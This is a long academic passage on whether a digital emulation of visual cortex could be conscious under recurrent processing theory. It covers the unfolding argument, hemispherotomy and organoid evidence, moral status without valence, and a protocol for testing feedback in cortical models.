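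Defenders of the argument answer that a private observation becomes scientific evidence only when someone reports it. Even if they are right, experiments on people could still provide evidence about recurrence. Masks and magnetic pulses change the activity of brains that already have loops. Losing feedback might explain why people stop seeing in those experiments, even if an engineer could produce the same reports in a machine without loops.

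But this reply leaves open whether an unrolled emulation has experiences. Such an emulation has no physical loops, yet it calculates the same values in the same order as a recurrent one, and experiments on people haven't tested the effects of the loops separately from those of the computation.

### What happens when someone interferes with the circuit?

Two systems can give the same outputs under normal conditions but respond differently to damage. Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, argues that a recurrent network and its unrolled version may not remain equivalent when someone disturbs their structure.

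In the two-area example, if something destroys area 2 of the loop at 30 ms, area 1 never receives feedback again. In the unrolled circuit, the equivalent damage to a single part destroys only the copy of area 2 that represents its activity at 30 ms, and later copies still work.

| Time represented | Area 1, no damage | Area 1, loop with area 2 destroyed | Area 1, unrolled circuit with one copy of area 2 destroyed |
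|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 ms | 1.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 ms | 1.62 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 80 ms | 1.65 | 1 | 1.56 |

Kanai and Ma (2026) develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, using an even simpler system with two binary values, x and y, and a binary input. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if x's old value differs from the input and 0 otherwise. The output is x. In a recurrent machine, one register (a small store for a number) holds y throughout the run, so an experimenter can fix y by clamping that register. In the unrolled version, a different component holds y at each step, so the experimenter would have to clamp all of them. Kanai and Ma conclude that the machines are organised differently inside, although no test of their normal inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

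Doerig and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes as extra inputs, which a feedforward network could also be designed to handle. A builder could add a switch that turns off area 2 in every later copy, and the unrolled circuit would then respond like the damaged loop. But the builder would have to plan for every kind of interference, and some kinds, such as a broken wire, are not inputs.

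The reply shows that the two circuits work differently inside. Doerig and colleagues can accept that, since they claim only that experiments can't tell the circuits apart without measuring their internal workings. To conclude that only the loop has experiences, we also need a reason to think this internal difference matters to experience. Kanai and Ma leave that question open. The reply is therefore strongest when combined with the case for using neural evidence.

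Some critics also object to how the argument treats time. *Time consciousness* argues that unfolding assumes inputs arrive and outputs leave at discrete moments. Usher likewise suggests that the equivalence may hold only for static functions, not for patterns that develop over time. This objection has some force for a brain or an analogue circuit, which changes continuously and which a finite stack of copies might only approximate. It is much weaker for a digital emulation, which already advances in discrete steps that the unrolled circuit can match one by one.

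### Does the argument prove too much?

Doerig and colleagues think their argument does not apply to functional theories. They describe a feedforward version of the global workspace, in which one layer copies information to the next and any other process can read that information. This network still broadcasts information, so a workspace theorist can accept that it is conscious.

But other systems could give the same outputs without broadcasting anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list. It could pass any test of conversation without working anything out. If behaviour is the only evidence, no experiment can show that a person with a workspace is conscious and a machine with a large enough list isn't. The workspace theory would then be false or untestable for the same reason as Lamme's.

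Defenders of the unfolding argument have replied that if we define a workspace by its function, the list has one too. This reply saves the workspace theory only if "function" means little more than behaviour. But most functionalists think a mental state also depends on how the system gets from input to output, including how its internal states affect one another.

The objection is strong, and it affects the choice between readings of Lamme's theory. The functional reading requires a recurrent computation, which a list of answers doesn't perform. Someone who rejects the causal-structure reading because behaviour can't confirm it should therefore reject the functional reading too. Anyone who accepts internal evidence for the functional reading must also accept it for physical loops. The unfolding argument shows that behaviour alone can't settle which reading is right, but it doesn't show that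 either is unscientific.

### Does rapid plasticity break the equivalence?

Another reply appeals to learning. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that consciousness requires continual learning, using the unfolding argument and a related argument about substituting one system for another. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (June 2026) offers mathematical proofs that a recurrent network with rapidly changing connections is not equivalent to a static feedforward network.

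The proofs assume that the recurrent network's connection strengths change quickly enough to affect perception, and that these changes depend on the network's earlier activity. They compare this network with a feedforward one whose connections are fixed. The paper concludes that the unfolding argument doesn't stop researchers from testing whether plasticity or recurrence matters for consciousness. It doesn't claim to show that either is necessary.

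The two-area loop illustrates the difference that plasticity makes. Let w be the strength of the feedback connection, starting at 0.5. The connection becomes stronger when both areas are active:

A1(t + 10) = 1 + w(t) · A2(t)

w(t + 10) = w(t) + 0.1 · A1(t) · A2(t)

As before, A2(t + 10) = 0.8 · A1(t). By 30 ms, w has risen to 0.69, and at 40 ms area 1 reaches 1.78 instead of 1.56. An unrolled circuit with every feedback connection fixed at 0.5 would not reproduce this. The builder could give each copy a different fixed strength to match this run, but the circuit would fail with another input, because w would have changed differently in the loop.

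However, the builder can also unroll the learning rule. Each copy then needs a third unit that holds w. This unit receives the previous copy's w and the activities of its two areas, calculates the new strength and passes it on. Area 1 in the next copy multiplies this value by area 2's activity. The circuit now gives 1.78 at 40 ms and will match the learning loop for any input until it runs out of copies.

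Treating a connection strength in this way is not unusual. Clark and Abbott (2024), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, analyse a recurrent network in which the neurons and synapses are both variables that affect each other. A digital emulation with plasticity must likewise store each strength as a number and update it. If the unrolled circuit carries these numbers as signals, its own wiring can stay fixed.

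Plasticity therefore doesn't break the equivalence for a digital model that runs for a limited time. The proofs rule out static networks that don't carry the changing synapse strengths forward, or that are too small to do so. Size is a serious practical limit. The macaque model has about 6,000 synapses per neuron, so if all of them could change, unrolling one second would need 240 trillion units for the synapses and 40 billion for the neurons.

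Plasticity is also different from feedback. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* describes a network with no recurrent connections that remembers earlier inputs through changes in its synapses. No higher area in this network sends signals back to a lower one, so Lamme's theory gives no reason to think it has experiences. Even if plasticity made a network impossible to unroll, that wouldn't show that the network's feedback mattered.

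### Four ways to run an emulation

The same emulation could run on an ordinary computer, on the same computer after a compiler has reorganised its program, as a fully unrolled circuit, or as a lookup table. Suppose all four versions give the same outputs, and the original model has the right feedback and organises scenes as the visual cortex does.

**An ordinary computer.** The functional reading counts the program as recurrent, because each area's stored activity affects the other's next value.

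It is less clear whether the computer has the physical loops that the causal-structure reading requires. Chandaria and colleagues argue that current AI hardware lacks them, because the transistors that carry out one part of a calculation don't directly constrain those that carry out another. Neuromorphic chips are better candidates because they can combine memory and processing in the same components and let artificial neurons act on one another in parallel. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also holds that the physical organisation of digital computers would prevent them from having experiences like ours, whatever program they ran.

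Kanai and Ma are more permissive. Their recurrent machine could use ordinary memory cells, provided the cells persist, cause later states and respond in the right way when someone changes them. On this view, a memory cell that holds area 1's activity can influence its own later state through the processor.

Chandaria and colleagues describe the brain's physical loops as simultaneous, but this can't mean instantaneous, since spikes take time to travel between areas. The more important difference is that V1 and V2 can signal to each other while both remain active, whereas memory cells do nothing until a processor reads or rewrites them. Someone who thinks physical loops matter could reasonably require the kind of direct interaction that V1 and V2 have. Chandaria and colleagues also consider describing a machine in terms of larger modules instead of transistors. The test would then be whether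 changing one module affects the whole system, and whether cutting important links makes its overall activity collapse.

**A reorganised program.** A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor. It may reorder operations if this doesn't affect the results, for example by calculating area 2's new value before area 1's while keeping both old values available. This leaves the recurrence intact. It would be strange if reordering two independent calculations removed an emulation's experiences.

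More aggressive changes can remove part of the loop. If nothing outside the loop uses area 2's activity, a compiler could combine the two areas' rules into A1(t) = 1 + 0.4 · A1(t − 20). The program would still use earlier values of area 1, but it would no longer represent area 2 or exchange signals between areas. If the compiler knew every input in advance, it could calculate all the results beforehand and leave a program that only displayed them. Kanai and Ma call such a system a trace player. It matches the original only for the recorded input, and neither reading gives a reason to think that it has experiences while it plays the recording. Someone building an emulation should therefore check what the compiled program does, because the compiler may have removed loops that appear in the source code.

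In a fully unrolled circuit, each physical unit calculates one value and passes it on. Earlier states of the circuit affect later ones, but no unit's earlier state affects its own later state, so the circuit does not meet the feedback requirement under the causal-structure reading.

The functional reading could support either answer. Chandaria and colleagues argue that someone who cares only about the algorithm should treat a recurrent network and its feedforward equivalent alike. This is plausible for a circuit unrolled step by step, because the unrolled circuit applies the same two rules in the same order to the same values. A functionalist could still require a single stored state that keeps changing, but that is close to the causal-structure reading. The argument is much weaker for a feedforward network trained only to match the outputs, because it may never calculate anything corresponding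 to area 2.

A lookup table stores an output for every possible sequence of inputs. It has to keep track of the inputs so far, so its earlier states influence later ones, but it fails on every reading because it has no parts that correspond to areas 1 and 2. Kanai and Ma allow that a table could qualify if its parts changed and responded to interference as the original's did, but it would then be more than a table.

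The table would also be enormous. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a small recurrent system and a feedforward equivalent that match over four steps, with nine possible inputs at each step. A lookup table covering those four steps would need 9⁴, or 6,561, entries. For 30 steps it would need about 4 × 10²⁸ entries, whereas an unrolled circuit would need only 30 copies of the original circuit.

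| Version | Does a part's earlier state affect its later state? | Functional reading | Causal-structure reading | Weaker biological reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Yes, through the processor | Qualifies | Disputed, and fails if parts must interact directly | Qualifies if it simulates the required mechanisms |
| Reordered program | Yes, if the compiler keeps both areas | Qualifies | Same as for the ordinary computer | Qualifies if the compiler keeps the mechanisms |
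| Unrolled circuit | No | Probably qualifies if unrolled step by step | Fails | Probably qualifies if it also unrolls the mechanisms |
| Lookup table | Only in keeping track of the inputs | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The stronger biological reading excludes all four, since none of them contains the real chemistry.

The obvious way to fill the lookup table is to run the original emulation on every possible sequence of inputs and record its outputs. On the functional reading, those runs could involve an enormous number of experiences, even though the finished table would have none.

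## Could an emulation of sensory cortex alone have experiences?

Suppose a laboratory emulates a visual cortex and nothing else. The emulation receives images, and its feedback separates figures from backgrounds as feedback in a monkey's visual cortex does. It has no frontal lobes, no body and no long-term memory, and it can't report anything.

Recurrent processing theory seems to imply that an emulation of sensory cortex alone sees. Lamme holds that the participants in Scholte's experiment who reported no squares saw them anyway. If the frontal lobes add nothing to the experience itself, leaving them out shouldn't remove it. But the participants could have noticed the squares if they had paid attention, whereas nobody could ever access the emulation's experiences.

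Anyone who doubts that local loops are sufficient for experience will also doubt that an emulated sensory cortex alone could have experiences. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) explain that, under both workspace and higher-order theories, an isolated piece of brain would need more than local loops to be conscious. An emulated visual cortex lacks what either theory requires.

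Bayne and colleagues define an island of awareness as a conscious system that sensory input doesn't shape and that can't express itself through movement. An emulation that receives images is cut off only on the output side. People with locked-in syndrome are in a similar position. Brainstem damage leaves them able to move only their eyes, and some lose even that, but there is every reason to think they remain conscious. People who have gone blind can still have visual dreams and vivid hallucinations, so any experiences the emulation had might continue after the images stopped. These cases show that experience can survive without input or output. But all these people have frontal lobes, so it remains open whether a visual cortex alone can have experiences.

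### What are the background conditions?

The background conditions the theory assumes probably include some kinds of brainstem activity, as Kozuch suggests. The brainstem's arousal systems release chemicals, such as acetylcholine, that keep cortical neurons ready to fire. The thalamus also excites the cortex, as well as passing on signals from the eyes.

Such conditions could matter in two ways, which Bayne and colleagues call causal and constitutive. If brainstem activity matters only causally, something else could replace it, such as electrical or chemical stimulation of the cortex, just as a burning cigarette could start a forest fire that lightning might have started. If it is constitutive, it is part of what makes up the experience, and a cortex without it has no experience, however active. Brainstem activity could be constitutive without affecting what the person sees. For example,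 activity in V5 might make the experience one of motion, while brainstem activity helps make it an experience at all.

If activity in the brainstem and thalamus is only a causal condition for experience, an emulation can easily replace it by setting each cortical neuron's excitability to its waking value and adding random spikes at the rate the thalamus would normally provide. If that activity is constitutive, meaning that it is part of the experience itself, the brainstem or thalamus might have to be emulated as well. On the functional reading, though, anything that plays the same role could replace even a constitutive part. A fixed parameter would be enough if that role is to supply a steady level of excitation, but not if it is to respond to what the cortex does.

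Bayne and colleagues suggest that the answer may differ between structures. The brainstem's arousal systems and the thalamic nuclei near the midline may only adjust how excitable the cortex is, while other thalamic nuclei, which help to integrate distant cortical areas, may be constitutive of experience. This division is plausible because arousal chemicals spread widely and carry little information about any particular image, whereas a thalamic nucleus that exchanges signals with the visual cortex could be part of the recurrent loops. A cautious builder would therefore emulate the thalamus and set the arousal level by hand.

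### Disconnected hemispheres

Surgeons sometimes create something close to an isolated cortex. In a hemispherotomy, they treat severe childhood epilepsy by cutting a damaged hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply, so it stays alive but can't control the body and receives almost no sensory input. The child remains conscious through her other hemisphere and can talk about her experiences, but she can't say whether the disconnected hemisphere has any of its own.

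Brain scans showing organised networks of activity in a surgically disconnected hemisphere are poor evidence that it has experiences, because these networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reported such networks in the disconnected hemispheres of two young patients, and a classifier judged the pattern to be like that of minimally conscious patients. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* describes a later study of 26 people, some of them 19 years after surgery, in which all seven of the brain's core networks still appeared to be active.

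Bayne, Seth and Massimini later co-wrote *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* with Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025). The study compared EEG recordings from 10 awake children before surgery and between about 7 and 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children. In the other three, who are the closest human cases to an isolated sensory cortex, they disconnected only the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side, a region that includes the visual areas but not the frontal lobe.

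The researchers measured how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. After surgery, it became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all 10 children. The average steepness there was between the values for the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep in 44 healthy children. On the other side, the EEG still looked like that of wakefulness. The three children with smaller disconnections showed much the same pattern.

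Loss of input from below the cortex is the most likely cause, because the awake hemisphere had also lost its connections to the other side but kept its brainstem and thalamic input. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of split-brain patients, likewise reports that cutting the link between the hemispheres in adulthood isn't enough to make one sleep while the other stays awake.

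Colombo and colleagues conclude that the disconnected cortex probably has little or no awareness, but they note several reasons for caution. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite large slow waves. In a survey they cite, people woken from the deepest sleep reported no experience only about 70% of the time. Scalp electrodes can also miss small patches of wake-like activity. The state also isn't ordinary sleep, since the waves were smaller and slower than usual and there were no spindles, the short bursts that the thalamus generates.

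### Keeping an isolated cortex awake

During slow waves, cortical neurons alternate between firing and falling silent together. A toy model shows how background input could prevent this. Let a group of neurons be either active (A = 1) or silent (A = 0). Activity sustains itself through the group's own recurrent connections, but it also builds up fatigue, f. The brainstem and thalamus supply a steady background drive, b. The group is active at the next moment if

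A + b − f > 0.5

and silent otherwise. Fatigue follows activity with a time constant τ of 200 ms:

τ · df/dt = −f + 1.2 · A

With b at 0.6, an active group falls silent when fatigue reaches 1.1 and becomes active again when fatigue drops to 0.1. The active and silent phases each last 200 · ln(11), or about 480 ms, so the group completes about one cycle per second.

| Background drive | What the group does |
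|---|---|
| 0.4 | Stays silent, apart from a burst when a chance input pushes it over the threshold |
| 0.6 | Switches between activity and silence about once a second |
| 0.8 | Stays active, because fatigue never rises enough to stop it |

Researchers have found patterns like the first two in pieces of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain. Bayne and colleagues describe 10 by 6 mm pieces that became active only once every 10 to 33 seconds. Pieces measuring 30 by 20 mm, in which neurons can excite each other more, produced slow waves about once a second.

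An emulation needn't have this problem, because its builders can raise the background drive until activity is continuous. Large cortical models already receive random spikes that serve a similar purpose. The disconnected hemispheres are therefore little evidence either way about whether an emulation in a wake-like state would be conscious, since the best evidence that the hemispheres are unconscious is a feature the emulation would lack. If subcortical activity is constitutive of consciousness, raising the drive would make the cortex's activity wake-like without producing experience.

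Slow waves also do not settle whether the cortex has experiences under Lamme's theory. If a loop between two areas takes 20 ms, a 480 ms active phase allows 24 exchanges. Colombo and colleagues argue that the silent periods prevent complex recurrent interactions between neurons, and the loss of figure-ground modulation in anaesthetised monkeys suggests that the loops do fail in such states. But nobody has shown that they fail throughout every active phase of a disconnected human hemisphere.

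A more informative biological case would be an isolated cortex that was awake and could still receive images. Bayne and colleagues suggest studying animals in which surgeons disconnect a hemisphere but preserve its visual input. If stimulation also kept that hemisphere awake, researchers could test whether it still separated figures from backgrounds. This would show whether Lamme's stage 3 can occur in isolation, but not whether the hemisphere had any experience.

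Whole brains outside the body raise a similar question. In 2019, Vrselja and colleagues restored circulation and some cellular functions to pig brains up to four hours after death. They saw synaptic activity but no EEG signal, perhaps because the solution they pumped through the brains contained a drug that suppresses neural activity. A revived brain would have a brainstem and thalamus, so it could be conscious even if a cortex alone couldn't.

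### Brain organoids

Organoids are small three-dimensional structures grown from human stem cells. Some produce electrical waves with features like those of a premature baby's EEG. Like an isolated emulation, an organoid has no body, but it has also never been part of an animal that saw anything.

In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) ask what several theories of consciousness imply about a related system, DishBrain, which is a culture of cortical cells on a chip. In a simple version of the video game Pong, the chip signalled the ball's position to the cells and used their activity to move the paddle, and the cells got better at hitting the ball. Montoya and Montoya conclude that, of the theories they consider, only integrated information theory allows the culture to be conscious. They think recurrent processing theory excludes it because the culture lacks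 cortical layers and complex areas, and so has very little recurrent processing.

Montoya and Montoya's conclusion is reasonable if the theory requires perceptual organisation, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the cells grouped features into objects. The lack of layers is a weaker reason, because neurons can form loops without layers, and the most literal version of the theory requires only loops. Montoya and Montoya also take the theory to apply only to human and perhaps monkey cortex, but Lamme doesn't rule out applying it even to insects.

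Bayne and colleagues point out that consciousness might require a history of interaction with the world, which organoids lack. An emulation that copied an adult's synapses would inherit the effects of such a history without having lived through it. A model that started with random connections and never received a structured image would be more like an organoid. It would probably also fail to organise scenes, so on Lamme's later account we would have little reason to think it saw anything.

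### How small could it be, and how many subjects would it contain?

Recurrent processing theory sets no minimum number of neurons, so very small networks are a problem for it. The anatomy of vision suggests a more useful minimum for an emulation. Kozuch begins with a version of the theory in which each kind of visual content depends on a loop between V1 and the area that specialises in that content. Loops with V5 would produce experiences of motion, and loops with V4 would produce experiences of colour. He also considers whether V2 must take part, because V1 has fewer connections to the higher areas than V2 does.

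On this account, an emulation of V1, V2 and V5 might see movement without colour, and an emulation of V1, V2 and V4 might see colour without movement. Both experiences are hard to imagine. Patients with Riddoch syndrome seem to have something like the first, but they also have the rest of a brain. *Theories of Consciousness* illustrates the biological view by identifying the experience of motion with a brain state that "includes" activity in the motion area, which leaves open how much else the state must contain.

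Suppose the emulation contains a group of visual areas and a group of auditory areas, with loops within each group but no connections between the groups. If the loops in each group are sufficient for experience, there is both seeing and hearing, but no subject does both, so it seems natural to count two subjects. If the emulation instead contained two single areas with no connection between them, there might be no subject, because neither area would have the loops between areas that Kozuch requires.

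One way to count subjects is to treat two areas as part of the same subject if signals can travel from each to the other, directly or through other areas. A one-way connection from the visual group to the auditory group leaves two subjects because no signals return, and adding a connection back makes one. This rule follows the theory's emphasis on loops but implies that a single weak synapse could merge two subjects into one. Requiring a minimum connection strength would avoid that result, but recurrent processing theory doesn't include one. The theory is about when a visual content is conscious and has no criterion for whose experience it is.

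Disconnected hemispheres raise the same question. Bayne and colleagues ask whether, if one were conscious, the patient's skull would contain a second subject with interests of its own or one subject with two separate streams of experience. Tobias Bauer, who worked on the brain scans of 26 patients, told Scientific American that two working brains would mean a second personality and "a second everything". The case for a single subject is that both hemispheres belong to one body with one past. Unconnected areas in an emulation don't share a body, so there is less reason to treat them as one subject.

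The number of subjects matters if each has a separate moral claim. If a laboratory removed the connections between the left and right halves of an emulated visual cortex to save memory, it might double that number.

### Does seeing matter morally by itself?

Most human experiences have valence: they feel good or bad to some degree. An isolated visual cortex might see a face without liking it, fearing it or wanting it to go away. In Lamme's account, conscious vision involves organising a scene, which doesn't by itself make the scene pleasant or unpleasant.

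The philosopher Peter Singer argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. On this view, an emulation that could see but felt nothing good or bad would have no moral claims. Researchers could show it anything, run it for any length of time and delete it without wronging it. Other philosophers think that desires can also give a being interests, because someone whose aims fail is worse off even if she never feels bad about it. An emulation that had no desires either would still have no interests on this view.

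David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues that a being can matter morally without valence. He imagines Vulcans, named after the *Star Trek* characters, who are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. Killing one to save a little time on a journey would surely be wrong. But Chalmers' Vulcans think and have goals, and killing one may be wrong because it ends the Vulcan's projects. The example shows that things other than valence could matter, but it doesn't show that a being that only sees would matter morally.

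An emulation that can see might also have valence that its builders haven't noticed. This is a stronger reason for caution than the view that any experience matters, even without valence. Perhaps having experiences is enough to earn the emulation some consideration, but if nothing can go well or badly for it, no way of treating it is better for it than any other. Someone who holds this view might object to turning the emulation off because its experience is valuable. But the same reasoning would give a laboratory a reason to start more copies and leave them looking at a blank wall, which is hard to believe.

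How likely an emulation of sensory cortex is to suffer depends on which areas it includes. Some people with brain damage can feel that a stimulus is painful without minding it, so the sensory side of pain can occur without its unpleasantness. If the unpleasantness requires areas outside the sensory cortex, an emulated touch area might register an injury without suffering. But an emulation that included the insula, a region involved in pain and disgust, would be much more worrying than one of the visual areas V1 and V2. A visual model that received reward and punishment signals would also be much more worrying if those signals did more than adjust its synapses.

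A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the choice of moral view matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that local loops are sufficient for experience, a 50% chance that software loops count if they are, and then a 50% chance that the emulation meets the background conditions. The chance that it sees is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. If it sees, suppose there is a 5% chance that its experiences have valence. The chance that it has experiences with valence is then 0.25%, or one in 400. The relevant figure is 5% for someone who thinks any experience matters morally, and 0.25% for someone who requires valence. Running a thousand copies doesn't average out the risk. The same theory is true or false for all of them, so either nearly all have experiences or nearly none do.

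At such odds, a ban on visual cortex models would be excessive. The large models that receive only random spikes have no scene to see, and restricting them would prevent a lot of useful research while providing very little protection. Precaution makes more sense for models that organise images through feedback and run in a wake-like state. A laboratory could record which of its models do both, and seek outside review before adding pain-related areas or signals of reward and punishment. It could also lower the background drive whenever an experiment doesn't need a wake-like state. That would probably reduce the chance of experience, but it wouldn't eliminate it, because slow waves can also occur in conscious people.

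Existing rules may not require such a review. Bayne and colleagues ask whether conscious organoids should come under animal welfare law or need a new legal framework. Emulations fit animal welfare law even less well, because they contain no living tissue. Until emulations have their own rules, the laboratory's funders or ethics committee could require the review, starting with the few projects that combine sensory cortex with circuits for pain or reward.

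## How could the feedback in an emulation be tested?

Asking an emulation what it sees would be a poor test of its feedback. Lamme's theory separates experience from report, so a system that reports nothing might still see. An emulation of a whole person would say it saw the square as long as its outputs were right, with or without feedback loops. An emulation of sensory cortex alone couldn't answer.

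Simpler behaviour isn't much better evidence. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* points out that rodents can still respond to some simple visual stimuli after researchers silence or remove their visual cortex. In *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*, Supèr and Romeo (2011) cite findings that monkeys could still detect textured figures after losing V3, V4 and two motion areas. An emulation with a robot body might therefore find the square without the late V1 activity that interests Lamme, so the tests have to measure the emulation's internal activity.

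### A test protocol

An emulation is in one way easier to test than an animal, because an experimenter can record every neuron and remove a single set of connections at a chosen moment. Ciceri, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* that removing only the feedback is hard in mice, because silencing the ends of feedback axons with light works only partly or too slowly, and silencing the cells those axons come from also changes activity in the higher area.

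The protocol below repeats the main animal experiments on V1 in the emulation.

| Step | Expected result | Result that would count against the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Show a figure and a background with identical lines in the neuron's patch | The first responses match, then the figure produces more firing | The responses never diverge, or they differ from the first spikes |
| Cut only the feedback to V1 | The first response survives, but filling-in disappears | The late difference is unchanged, or the first response collapses |
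| Add a mask at several delays | Early masks remove the late difference but not the first response, and late masks spare both | The late difference survives even the earliest masks |
| Weaken the NMDA current | The late difference shrinks much more than the first response | Both shrink equally, or the late difference doesn't change |
| Imitate anaesthesia | Neurons still signal the slant of the lines, but the late difference disappears | The late difference survives at full strength |
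| Compare the layers with recordings | The late input arrives mainly outside layer 4 | The late input arrives mainly in layer 4 |

Lamme's theory predicts that organising the scene depends on recurrence, and the steps using textures, the cut, the mask and anaesthesia test this prediction. The expectations about NMDA receptors and layers come from monkey physiology. An emulation that failed only the receptor and layer tests would differ from monkey cortex, but on the functional reading it could still have the right kind of feedback.

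The experimenter can copy the pictures used by Schnabel and colleagues. They placed a striped circle so that a neuron's receptive field fell on the circle's centre or edge, or moved the circle to the other side of the screen so that the field fell on the background. They also swapped the two stripe directions between trials to keep the stripes inside the field matched. The circle was about twice as wide as the receptive field, so its edge stayed outside the field when the field was at the centre.

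Finding the moment when the responses diverge takes many trials. Suppose 500 neurons fire a total of 100 spikes in 10 ms when they respond to the background, and the figure adds five. If the neurons fire independently, the difference varies by chance by about 14 spikes on a single trial. The average difference would reach three times its chance variation after about 75 trials. If the figure adds 30 spikes, three trials are enough. With too few trials, an experimenter would miss the small initial difference and conclude that feedback arrives later than it does.

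Higher areas send V1 some spikes even when there is nothing to see, so cutting the feedback could weaken the late response just by making V1 less excitable. An emulation can avoid this problem. The experimenter first runs it with a blank screen and saves the feedback spikes, then shows the picture but gives V1 the saved spikes in place of the live ones. If all the runs use the same starting state and random numbers, V1's activity will match that of the intact emulation exactly until the first feedback about the picture would have arrived. The experimenter could also cut the feedback from V2 separately, to find out whether the response to the figure's edges depends on V2 or on horizontal connections, which the monkey lesions couldn't establish.

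In monkeys, V1 responds 40 ms after a picture appears and filling-in starts at 120 ms, so a mask that appears less than 80 ms after the picture does should reach V1 before filling-in begins. In one study, reported in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, people saw figures for 100 ms, with masks added 0, 50 or 100 ms after the figures disappeared, on the assumption that masks add noise to recurrent processing. By the monkey timings, all of these masks would arrive after filling-in had begun, so a test of an emulation also needs shorter displays. The mask is the weakest step on its own, because a new picture will overwrite late activity even in a network without feedback.

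Weakening the NMDA current also lowers V1's total excitation. The experimenter can add AMPA current to restore the average firing rate, then check whether the late difference is still smaller. If it is, the reduction comes from losing the NMDA current's slowness or voltage dependence. The NMDA test deserves less weight than the cut, since memantine, an NMDA blocker, strengthened a feedback-related signal in people.

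The modeller could imitate anaesthesia by prolonging inhibitory currents and lowering the background drive. Weakening the feedback connections directly would be a mistake, because it would only repeat the test in which they are cut.

The layer comparison needs recordings from the same species as the emulation. Schnabel and colleagues traced the extra activity in awake mice to synaptic input in layers 2 and 3, but in monkeys late input also reaches layer 5.

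### Has anyone run these tests?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the whole protocol on a large cortical model. Several have run parts of it, mostly on small networks or on models that average over whole areas.

The closest study to such a test is *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, from July 2026. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to compare two signals under changing instructions, then removed selected connections to see which ones mattered. Connections between inhibitory neurons were essential, and the researchers looked for signs of the same pattern in publicly available recordings from mouse V1. However, each signal in the main tasks was just +1 or −1, so the networks had no scene to organise.

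Ciceri's team weakened or cut individual feedback connections in a model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population for each of three mouse areas: V1, parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex. After a medium-strength stimulus, V1 showed a second wave of activity in 71% of runs. Even slightly weakening the connection from parietal cortex to V1 abolished this wave. Cutting the direct connection from prefrontal cortex to V1 also abolished it when the stimulus was fairly weak, but a stronger stimulus could restore it. The prefrontal signal mostly reached V1 through parietal cortex, so a test that cuts one feedback connection at a time can miss feedback that takes an indirect route.

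The wave in Ciceri's model is the late activity linked to report, which fits Lamme's stage 4 better than his stage 3. The researchers treat its appearance as detection of the stimulus, much as Klatzmann and colleagues do with lasting frontal activity. These definitions are reasonable for modelling what animals report, but a test of Lamme's theory can't use them because they assume that experience accompanies access.

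Other models simulate changes in the overall level of consciousness. *Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states* (2025) models the whole human cortex under xenon, an anaesthetic that probably blocks NMDA receptors. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (2026) simulates brain damage and altered inhibition in a spiking network based on the workspace theory. Neither study addresses whether feedback separates figures from backgrounds. *Contextual modulation emerges by integrating feedforward and feedback processing* (Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this question by modelling how a stimulus's surroundings affect neurons in mouse visual cortex.

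### Passing without the right feedback

A network can separate figures from backgrounds without feedback. In *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010) built one from three layers of spiking neurons, which processes the two slants separately. Each second-layer neuron receives excitation from the neuron directly below it and inhibition from every active first-layer neuron that prefers the same slant. A large background activates many first-layer neurons, so the inhibition outweighs the excitation and silences the second layer there. A small figure activates too few for this, so its second-layer neurons keep firing.

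This network has no feedback, yet its figure signal took about three times as long to appear at low contrast as at high contrast. A delay is therefore not enough to show that a signal depends on feedback. Cutting feedback would show that this network's figure signal doesn't depend on it, because the signal would stay the same.

Supèr and Romeo then added inhibitory feedback to a two-layer version. The neurons fired in bursts about nine times a second without feedback but steadily with it, and the feedback also increased the difference between figure and background in the second layer. It helped only if it arrived within 100 ms after the first spikes. When the researchers reduced the feedforward connections to 80% of their original strength, the figure signal vanished without feedback but was strong with it.

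Cutting the feedback in this model would therefore remove part of the figure signal when the input is strong and all of it when the input is weak. An experimenter who tried only one contrast might conclude that feedback is essential or that it merely helps, depending on the contrast chosen. In Ciceri's model, the effect of a cut also depends on stimulus strength. Each step of the protocol should use several contrasts.

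A digital twin could pass the texture step by copying late activity from recordings. If its training data included animals with silenced higher areas, it could learn how silencing them affects V1. The experimenter must therefore remove connections inside the emulation, not just switch on an input that represents silencing.

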